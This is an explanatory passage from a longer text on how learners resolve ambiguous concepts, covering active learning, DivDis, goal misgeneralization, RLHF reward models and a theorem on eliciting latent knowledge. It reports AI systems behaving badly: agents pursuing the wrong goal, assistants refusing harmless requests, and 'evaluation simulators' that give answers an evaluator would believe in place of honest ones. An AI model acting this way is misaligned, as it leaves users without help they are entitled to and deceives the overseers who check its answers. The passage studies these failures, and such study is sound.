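Forbidding mistakes can make a learner ask far too often. Suppose the category is defined by a rule that joins some of *n* yes/no attributes with "and". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. A KWIK learner, which must avoid mistakes, may have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows in proportion to 2^(*n*/2). With 30 attributes, the first learner makes at most 31 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of 33,000 questions.

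Inconsistent answers add to the cost. If people disagree about a case, the learner can aim to estimate the chance that a person would say "yes". Getting within ε of the true chance, with probability 1 − δ, takes

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

answers, or about 1,060 for an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence. That is the cost for a single kind of case.

The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be in the set. Suppose a learner considers "cloudy", "dark" and "no shadows on the ground", but not "tank". For a photo of a tank in bright sunshine, all three hypotheses predict "no tank", so the learner gives that answer without requesting a label. A label that contradicted every hypothesis would show that the correct one is missing, but the learner requests labels only where its hypotheses disagree.

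Taylor and colleagues discuss a version of KWIK that partly drops this assumption. Even for simple linear hypotheses, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they wrote in 2016, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

Two other ways to detect ambiguity are Bayesian learning and conformal prediction. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to many hypotheses, so it would be uncertain about a tank photographed in sunshine, but only if one of its variables were how much the light level matters. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the right one about, say, 95% of the time. For the tank in sunshine, the set might contain both labels, which would reveal the ambiguity. But the guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones,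 and 95% is too low where a single error could be disastrous.

### Training a network to hold rival hypotheses

A neural network can fit the same examples with far too many different hypotheses for a program to list. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead trained a network to find a few that differ in useful ways. In one of their motivating examples, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

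Their method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, called heads, each of which classifies every image. In most of the experiments there were two. Training needs a set of labelled examples and a set of unlabelled ones from the place of use, and it minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = (heads' errors on labelled examples) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (imbalance).

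The first term makes every head fit the labels. Mutual information, calculated on the unlabelled examples, measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's, and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues used it instead of simply rewarding disagreement because one head could disagree by reversing all of another head's answers on the unlabelled examples while relying on the same feature. The last term keeps each head's proportion of "yes" answers close to an expected value, so that a head can't become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

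Suppose the unlabelled photographs in the tank example are split equally among the four combinations of tank or no tank and cloudy or not cloudy. "Tank" and "cloudy" then agree on half of the photographs, and knowing whether a photograph shows a tank doesn't help predict whether it is cloudy. Their mutual information is zero, so training could make one head detect tanks and the other detect clouds.

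The second stage chooses between the heads. The program ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, a person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly. A person could also choose a head without labelling more images, by looking at maps of which parts of an image each head relies on.

The main test used pictures of water birds and land birds. In the labelled set, water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. Lee and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while a pair of networks trained in the ordinary way reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose between two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting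 than two other methods did with 128.

On another task, the labelled images paired a handwritten 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. One label was enough to pick the better head. DivDis also beat five other methods at recognising tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, with 90.4% accuracy against 86.7% for the next best. It was less successful on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1%, but tuning it required knowing which group each image belonged to.

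Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, investigated when such methods fail. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example. D-BAT works best when the spurious feature gives the wrong answer on all the unlabelled examples, while DivDis works best when it gives the wrong answer on half of them. Either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion was different. If the spurious feature gives the right answer on every unlabelled example, as it does on the labelled ones, neither method can separate the two features.

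The choice of network also had a large effect. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and no network was best on both collections tested. Looking for more than two hypotheses did not make up for this drop.

The sixteen tank concepts show why diversity is not enough. On a balanced set of photographs, three pairs of them are independent. One pair is "tank" and "cloudy". Another is "tank in the morning, cloudy in the afternoon" and "cloudy in the morning, tank in the afternoon". Because all three pairs have zero mutual information, only the network's inductive bias can favour the pair that people would find sensible.

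Benoit and colleagues also prove that a long list of diverse hypotheses may contain no good one. With *n* unlabelled cases, there can be 2*n* − 1 hypotheses where any two agree on at most half the cases and none is right about more than half. The tank example has four missing kinds of photograph, so there can be seven such hypotheses. If the correct concept is "tank", the seven are "cloudy", "tank or cloudy", "tank and cloudy", and four that depend on the time of day. A person choosing among these seven could answer every question correctly and still get a useless detector.

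### HappyFaces and the ACE agent

Aligned AI built a public benchmark, HappyFaces, around an ambiguity much like the one Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The labels therefore fit both an expression detector and a word detector, and the benchmark doesn't designate either as the correct one. A program has to produce both detectors, using unlabelled images in which the word and the expression sometimes conflict.

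The score is the average accuracy of the two detectors on a balanced set. A program that finds only one rule and uses it for both detectors scores 75%, because it is always right about one feature and right half the time about the other. The task is harder when fewer of the unlabelled images have conflicting features. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when one in ten had them. Once a system has both detectors, a person can show which one they want by answering a single question about a smiling face marked "SAD".

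The same company's ACE agent applied this approach to CoinRun, the game in which agents trained to get a coin had learned to run to the right. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the agent first moved through 50 new levels without any reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared what it recorded there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. It could show a person one typical picture of success for each goal. After the person picked the coin, the agent trained in the new levels using its own estimate of the reward.

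The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that asked no question and pursued the average of the two goals got it in 65.42%. In levels where the standard agent jumped against the wall forever, the ACE agent went back for the coin. The company reported these results itself, and its algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't see how it produced those two goals rather than others.

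Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that ACE itself tests which goal best accounts for the new data. The company's paper describes no such test, and the information about which goal the designers intended came from the person's choice. It is hard to see how a test could have supplied it, since the new levels contained no rewards and would look the same whichever goal the designers had in mind.

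### How many questions does it take?

A learner that can choose its questions may need far fewer labels than one that receives random examples. Suppose the farmer wants only photographs in which a cow fills enough of the picture, and the app has to find out how much is enough. To get the error down to 0.001, the app needs on the order of 1/0.001 = 1,000 random labelled photographs. It can instead collect 1,000 unlabelled photographs, sort them by the size of the cow and ask about the middle one. If the farmer says "yes", the cut-off lies in the lower half, and the app asks about the middle of that half. Each answer halves the range, so the app needs only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, answers. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the same comparison for a million labels, where 20 answers are enough.

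How many questions the app can avoid depends on the shape of the category. Suppose the farmer instead wants photographs taken during milking, and these make up one photograph in 1,000. If the app arranges the photographs by time of day and asks about them, it may need hundreds of questions to get one "yes". After that, about 20 more are enough to find when milking starts and ends. If the farmer begins by pointing out one milking photograph, the app can skip the long search. Taylor and colleagues mention a related result, that letting a learner ask for a counterexample to its current hypothesis can sometimes reduce the number of questions exponentially.

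Dasgupta describes a general measure of this difference, the disagreement coefficient, for a learner that asks about a case whenever any of its surviving hypotheses disagree. Take all hypotheses that differ from the correct one on at most a proportion *r* of cases, and let *D*(*r*) be the proportion of cases on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of

*D*(*r*) / *r*

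over all *r*. For a cut-off on a line, these hypotheses disagree only about cases within *r* on either side of the correct cut-off, so the coefficient is at most 2*r*/*r* = 2. For a very short milking time, any other very short period counts as a nearby hypothesis. Such periods can fall anywhere in the day, so *D*(*r*) is 1 and the coefficient can reach about 1/*r*, or 1,000 when *r* is 0.001. Leaving out some smaller factors, the number of labels grows as

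θ × *d* × log(1/ε),

where θ is the coefficient and *d* measures how rich the set of hypotheses is. With random labels it grows as *d*/ε, so a coefficient near 1/ε cancels the advantage of choosing.

The number of hypotheses also sets a minimum number of questions. In the worst case, a yes/no answer eliminates at most half of the remaining hypotheses, so a learner that starts with *N* needs at least log₂ *N* answers, or four for the sixteen tank concepts. A learner that considers every possible concept still has to ask about every case, so choosing questions well can't replace an inductive bias.

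Choosing questions also helps less when no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose the best available rule is wrong 10% of the time and the learner wants to get within 1 percentage point of it. Labelling randomly chosen cases then takes on the order of 1,100*d* labels. No method of choosing cases can guarantee that accuracy with fewer than about 100*d*, because any single case may be an exception to the rule. The saving is about tenfold, which is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold saving from 1,000 to 10.

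Poorly chosen questions can lose most of the advantage of asking, even when a perfect rule exists. Some programs pick any two surviving hypotheses and ask about a case that distinguishes them. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* (Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav, 2016) notes that this can take exponentially many questions where a number proportional to the number of conditions would be enough, because each answer may eliminate very few hypotheses. The paper's program starts from a case that belongs to the category and assumes that everything about it matters. If the case is red, metal and square, the program asks whether something metal and square but not red also belongs. If it does, colour is irrelevant; otherwise, red is required.

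With 30 independent attributes, this takes 30 questions. A KWIK learner may need tens of thousands for the same kind of rule because it can't choose which cases it receives. When attributes depend on each other, there may be no case that differs in only one of them, so the program has to look for a small group of cases that together settle the question.

### Questions that miss the ambiguity

All these counts assume that the learner is asking about the right set of hypotheses. Many programs keep only their current best rule and ask about the cases closest to its border. Suppose a program has learned to recognise tanks by how dark the picture is. It is least sure about pictures of medium brightness, so it might generate grey patterns and ask whether they show tanks. None of them do, so the person says "no" each time. These correct answers only refine the border of the wrong concept. The program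 concludes that a picture has to be very dark to show a tank, and it never asks about a tank in the sun.

A program could find a useful question by comparing "dark" with a rival concept such as "tank", which DivDis tries to make possible. If the program invents its own pictures, it can produce some that nobody can label, like a pattern halfway between a tank and a tree. Choosing from a collection of real photographs avoids this, but the collection must include a tank in the sun. If it lacks one, as the labelled photographs do, the program can't find a picture that separates the two concepts.

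Selective questions can also make the learner's own sample unrepresentative. In Dasgupta's example, cases lie along a line in four groups that contain, from left to right, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of them. The learner must choose a cut-off and answer "no" for every case to its left and "yes" for every case to its right. The correct answers are "no" for the first group, "yes" for the second, "no" for the left half of the third and "yes" for its right half, and "yes" for the fourth.

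The best cut-off lies between the first two groups and misclassifies only the left half of the third, which is 2.5% of cases. But the first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups, so the learner puts its first cut-off near the middle of the line, in the third group. It then repeatedly asks about a case close to the cut-off and adjusts the cut-off slightly. Even with an unlimited number of labels, it never asks about the second group, and it settles on a cut-off that gets all of that group wrong, for an error of 5%.

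One remedy is to keep all the plausible hypotheses instead of only the best one. After the first labels, every cut-off between the two large groups is still possible, so the hypotheses disagree about the second group and the learner asks about it. Another is to choose questions partly at random and apply the weights used for lopsided samples, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford do in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* describes a method that is more likely to ask about a case if its label would help separate the best remaining classifiers. The weights can't make up for kinds of cases missing from the collection.

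### Searching for situations where goals come apart

In a game or simulation, developers can create the missing cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents with an opponent that looks for levels where they do badly. One of their games is a version of the cheese maze, in which the agent is a mouse and the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

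Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, and each level is worth at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training is never perfect, and it can easily miss a difference that small. The opponent instead looks at regret in a single level:

regret = (highest possible reward) − (reward the agent gets).

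The agent's regret is high in a level where it runs to an empty corner and leaves the cheese, so the opponent selects more levels like that. The agent is then trained to minimise its largest expected regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the highest possible reward under any mix of the levels. They also prove that, under ordinary training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still be within ε of the best average reward if the levels that reveal the difference make up at most a fraction ε of the total.

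Real training methods only approximate the ideal opponent. In two of the three games tested, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals, much more than the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method edited levels and calculated regret exactly, and it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When no such levels existed at the start, it could still succeed if its edits could create them.

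Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the highest possible reward. A practical substitute for that reward is the highest one the agent has ever earned in the level. This worked badly in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In levels with many keys and few chests, agents seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done. The method that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training.

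Even a perfect opponent depends on the reward being correct in the levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in just these unusual cases. A programmer can easily write a rule that rewards a mouse for reaching cheese. But if developers have only examples of good outcomes, a reward model trained on mazes with cheese in the corner might also reward the mouse for reaching an empty corner. An agent that goes to the corner would then have no regret in that level, so the opponent would have no reason to select it. Where people can judge the outcome, they could supply the correct reward, and the opponent's search would be a way to find the questions to ask them.

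### Asking what a word means

A language model can ask about the rule itself instead of requesting a label. Asking "Do you want pictures of tanks or pictures taken on cloudy days?" resolves the ambiguity without a photograph of a tank in the sun, but the model can ask this only if it has thought of both possibilities. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases, and proposes a training method to improve this. Such training may help a model avoid some unnecessary questions and ask some it would have missed. But a model could be able to sort photographs by tanks or by weather and still not know which the user wants. Models can also learn to ask questions without learning when to ask them. Gopher, for example, asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2.

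Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested how well a program can work out the meanings of unfamiliar words by choosing what to ask. The title refers to an apocryphal story in which Captain Cook's expedition asked for the name of an animal and wrote down the reply without knowing what question the speaker thought he was answering. The experiments used 32 scenes that differed in shape, colour, motion and number of objects, and an invented language of six words, such as "zumu" for anything both red and fast. The learner was an ordinary program, not a language model. It showed a scene, saw which words the speaker used, and eliminated the meanings that did not fit.

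Before accepting a meaning, the program had to predict whether the speaker would use the word for several further scenes. In one version, it chose these scenes at random. In another, it chose the scenes that divided the remaining meanings most evenly, and if a word failed the first round of tests, it ran a second, stricter round. With random scenes, 12 of 50 runs ended with at least one false translation. With chosen scenes and the second round, none did, and the average number of correct translations rose from 4.18 to 4.72 out of six.

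The second round did not prevent errors by itself. In one run with random scenes, the program accepted "red triangle" as the meaning of "zumu". The speaker had used the word for only one test scene, a fast red triangle, which fits both meanings. A program that chooses scenes to distinguish between the remaining meanings would avoid this scene if a better one were available.

Cordella and Cappelli then tested the program by first showing it only the 24 scenes on which "red triangle" and "red and fast" agree. A learner that could not choose scenes settled on the wrong meaning in all 50 runs. The full program, which could construct other scenes, rejected "red triangle" every time. It found the correct meaning in 28 runs and left the word untranslated in the other 22. When the researchers removed the distinguishing scenes, no question could separate the two meanings. The program reported both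 in nine runs and gave no translation in the rest.

Two more words had meanings that the program could not represent. One of them applied whenever a scene contained more objects than the scene before it. Alone, the program left both words untranslated in all 30 runs. The researchers then let a language model suggest new rules, which the program checked against everything it had seen and against new scenes. With suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5, it translated these words correctly in 18% of attempts, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, without accepting a false meaning. This partly answers the objection that a KWIK learner is helpless if the correct hypothesis is missing from its set. A language model can add hypotheses that the designers did not list, and its bad suggestions do little harm if the tests are strict enough to reject them.

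The tests were strict partly because the program could construct almost any scene it needed in its tiny world, and the speaker always followed the rules of the invented language. In a further test, the researchers made the speaker wrongly add or omit each word with a fixed probability. At 2%, the program still made no false translations in 50 runs, but the average number of correct ones fell to 3.54 out of six. At 10%, it made five false translations over the 50 runs and left an average of 4.74 of the six words untranslated.

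## What do human comparisons add, and what do they leave open?

People find it hard to mark essays out of 100 consistently, but much easier to say which of two essays is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on choices of this kind. Developers sample two or more answers from a model for each of many prompts. People pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour. They can repeat the process with answers from the new model.

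Most developers turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training fits the scores by minimizing the total penalty over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is ln(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

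The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A reward model can therefore learn which of two answers to a dangerous request is less bad without learning that both are unacceptable.

### Judgements on the system's own answers

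A fixed sample contains only the cases someone thought to collect. When developers sample again after training, people judge the cases the system now produces, which may include its mistakes. If people had watched the CoinRun agents in levels with the coin placed at random, they would have seen some agents run past it. Comparing such a run with one that collected the coin would have distinguished collecting the coin from moving right, even if nobody had suspected that the agents had learned to move right.

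Without new comparisons, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, which is a main cause of over-optimisation. But new comparisons help only if they include the relevant alternatives.

What a reward model learns also depends on which answers people compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the case where no set of scores matches people's choices exactly. Training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to those choices on average, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Suppose people compare answer A only with B, and C only with D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves every prediction about these pairs unchanged, so the choices don't show whether C is better than A. The reward model will still rank A and C, but its inductive bias determines the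 order.

Some developers save labour by drawing the "preferred" answers from a good source, such as a strong model, and the "rejected" ones from a bad source. If they draw the two independently, Pukdee and colleagues show, the score that fits is

*r* = ln(probability of the answer from the good source / probability from the bad source).

This score measures how much more typical an answer is of one source than of the other. If the good source uses lists three times as often, and the sources are otherwise the same, a list adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to an answer's score. The reward model would then predict that people prefer the answer with the list 75% of the time, even if they don't care about lists.

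### What unlimited comparisons can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what developers could learn from unlimited data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, because more data could not distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group would lead the system to behave the same way.

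Suppose a delivery robot can arrive early, on time or never, and people always prefer early to on time and on time to never. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. The robot must choose between a safe road, on which it always arrives on time, and a shortcut, on which it arrives early half the time and otherwise never arrives. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average under both sets of rewards, but the safe road is worth 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The robot's choice therefore depends on how much people value arriving on time relative to the other two outcomes, which their comparisons don't show. People could settle this by comparing the two roads directly, with the risks stated.

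Inconsistent choices can tell us more than consistent ones, because how often people choose the better option can depend on how much better it is. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they prefer early to on-time delivery about 52% of the time when the rewards are 1 and 0.9, and about 71% of the time when they are 1 and 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with exactly this noise, between stretches of behaviour of any length, determine the reward for every step that can occur. If people compare only complete runs from the start, some ambiguity remains, but it does not affect which behaviour is best. For example, the comparisons cannot show whether the reward function gives a bonus for picking up a parcel and takes back an equivalent amount later.

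These proofs rely on the noise having the assumed form. A person might choose inconsistently because they are tired rather than because two outcomes are nearly equal. The comparisons also never determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the setting where people make the comparisons, so a later invention can cause the same problem that life support caused for the pictures from ancient Greece.

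Comparisons still have an advantage over demonstrations. Suppose the shortcut leaves the parcel dry half the time and wet half the time. A driver decides whether to take it based on the average value of the two outcomes, so rewards of 1 for dry and 1 for wet explain the driver's behaviour as well as 2 for dry and 0 for wet. If the road is then repaired so that parcels always stay dry, the shortcut is worth 1 under the first set of rewards and 2 under the second. People could distinguish between these rewards by comparing a dry delivery with a wet one, but not by collecting more demonstrations on the old road. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whenever the effects of actions change, a reward function learned from such demonstrations can be wrong by any amount.

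### Reward models that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

Real reward models learn from limited data, so they may differ even where unlimited comparisons would make them agree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured these differences. They trained five small language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

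The reward models agreed much less about new answers. When two reward models that started from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Training a summariser against one reward model made the reward models disagree even more about its summaries.

Averaging several reward models helped. A larger reward model preferred the best-of-64 summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, and 90% of the time when it was picked using the average score of five reward models built from different starting models. But averaging can't remove errors that all the reward models share. In the original comparisons, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the averaged score, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. The reward models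 all favoured lists, so a program that collected human judgments only where they disagreed could have missed the problem.

More recent work has found that the starting model can have a lasting effect on a reward model's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. In an earlier test, two reward models from the same developer learned from the same comparisons, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

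To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models based on Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from another data set brought the two close together, but both still differed from reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The models in these experiments were small, and one-word answers are a narrow test. Still, the comparisons probably contained little about love and freedom, so it is not surprising that the starting model's bias determined the result.

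Two reward models can score the same response differently, even when the question is an ordinary one. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes assistants that learned to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt, when their training weighted harmlessness heavily. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a separate one gave them negative scores.

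High scores on standard tests therefore give limited reassurance. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models agree with human choices on 94% of one widely used benchmark and 84% of its successor, but they give different scores to equally good answers. Training can then push a language model towards differences that don't matter. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on preferences that vary between users, and the best picked the right answer in only 69.97% of pairs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a benchmark's prompts was a poor guide to which reward model would produce the better language model, and that accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better one.

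### When the judges differ

So far, the judges could have been a single person. Suppose instead that 55% of them rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The reward model doesn't know who made each choice and gives each answer one score. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each answer wins the following share of its comparisons:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
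|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. B scores highest, although most judges prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, because no set of three scores fits all the choices.

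Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitted scores always rank answers by their average win rate when people compare all pairs equally often. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the fit, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. In the example, the model predicts that B wins 63% of the time against A and 82% against C, which averages 72.5%. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

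If we remove C from the sample, A wins 55% of the remaining comparisons and comes first. Including C therefore changes the winner, even though no judge ranks C first. If developers form pairs by drawing answers at random from a model, B comes first when C makes up more than 10% of the answers, and A comes first when C makes up less. Training on scores that favour B would make C rarer, so A could come first in the next round of comparisons even if the judges' preferences stayed the same.

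Writing C in many slightly different ways has the same effect as writing it more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are. People's choices between answers don't provide that measure, so designers have to choose one, as they do in clustering.

Judges who understand the system can also exploit it. If the 55% who favour A pretend to rank C above B, A's win rate stays at 55%, but B's falls to 45% and C's rises to 50%, so A now comes first.

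Putting B first isn't clearly a mistake, since no judge ranks B last and a company might want answers that everybody can accept. Developers who prefer to follow the majority can replace the judges' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, and A then comes first. Halpern and colleagues also discuss methods for finding a model whose answers people would prefer to those of any rival, without fitting scores. A comes first under these methods too, because it beats each of the others. Developers can't use comparisons to choose between the rules, because the choice depends on what they should want.

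Comparisons also don't show how strongly each person prefers one option. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of customers each lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant includes this information and 20% each gain 20, including it produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If the 20% gain only 2 each, including it produces an average loss of 0.4. People who always choose what they prefer would make the same choices in both cases, so the assistant would learn to leave the information out either way.

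Developers can recover some of this by recording who chose what. If choices split evenly between two answers, everybody may be indifferent, or two equal groups may hold strong opposite views. Asking each person the same question twice would help distinguish these cases, because people with strong views would usually repeat their choice and indifferent people would change it half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that requires rankings of three or more answers.

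Even without such records, a reward model can flag answers that people might disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Their data mixed comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness, without labeling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. Using the bottom of the predicted range as the score reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

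### Honest answers and answers that people would rate as true

Judges can agree and still all be wrong. This matters most when an AI system knows more than they do, because people will want to ask it about things they can't check. Researchers call the task of training a system to report what it believes in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on how far feedback can achieve this.

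The main example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine is therefore latent for the developers, meaning they don't observe it directly, though both they and the system can try to infer it from the measurements.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so it makes sense to reward such a system for correct answers.

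However, the developers can only reward answers that seem correct to the evaluator. The theorem is about a training strategy, which consists of a reward computed from what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data and a training algorithm. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 when the system's answer matches their own best guess and 0 otherwise. A system that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe is an "evaluation simulator". Yudkowsky had a similar worry about Hibbard's proposal to reward a machine for human agreement.

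If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, honesty costs it reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that earns the highest possible reward will then be dishonest on those questions. With perfect feedback, honesty costs nothing in training, but the problem does not go away. Their impossibility theorem assumes that

- the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions, but would make some in other conditions;
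- the strategy is indifferent between systems that earn the highest possible reward in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares two goals, "give the answer that is most probably true" and "give the answer the evaluator would believe". In training, the evaluator is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers and earn the same reward, just as "tank" and "cloudy" both fit the whole sample in the tank story. An indifferent strategy could therefore produce a system with either goal. Suppose every warm, dry day in training was sunny, and the evaluator judged it so. Later, a warm, dry day is overcast, and the system infers this from a wind pattern the evaluator doesn't understand. An honest system would answer "cloudy", but a simulator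 would answer "sunny".

The theorem's most important assumption is that training is indifferent between the two goals. The theorem shows that feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would go wrong. Real training has an inductive bias, which might favour either goal. A simulator may be harder to learn because it has to model the evaluator as well as the weather. But a language model has already learned a great deal from people's writing about what they believe. Experiments could measure which goal systems tend to learn, and a strategy that nearly always produced an honest system would not contradict the theorem.

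Better evaluation can also remove some of the ambiguity. Astronomers had to infer that Neptune existed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, and a sunshine sensor would similarly let the developers check the overcast day. But the guarantee still fails if the evaluator would be wrong under any condition that training doesn't cover.

The theorem covers only strategies that depend on what a system does, so it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such interpretability tools to provide feedback. An honest system and a simulator could give identical answers throughout training while computing them differently. Finding that difference is hard, as the experiments with contrast-consistent search showed.

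The difficulty is in one respect greater than the theorem shows. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine refers to something in the system's own model. A very advanced system might use quite different concepts, and then it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer to some human questions.

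## Do instructions and explanations settle what examples leave open?

Someone who shows a system examples can usually also tell it something about them. In the tank story, sixteen concepts fit the researchers' photographs. If the researchers add that the time of day doesn't matter, four concepts remain. If they instead add that the weather doesn't matter, only "tank" remains, because each of the other fifteen depends on the weather for at least one kind of scene.

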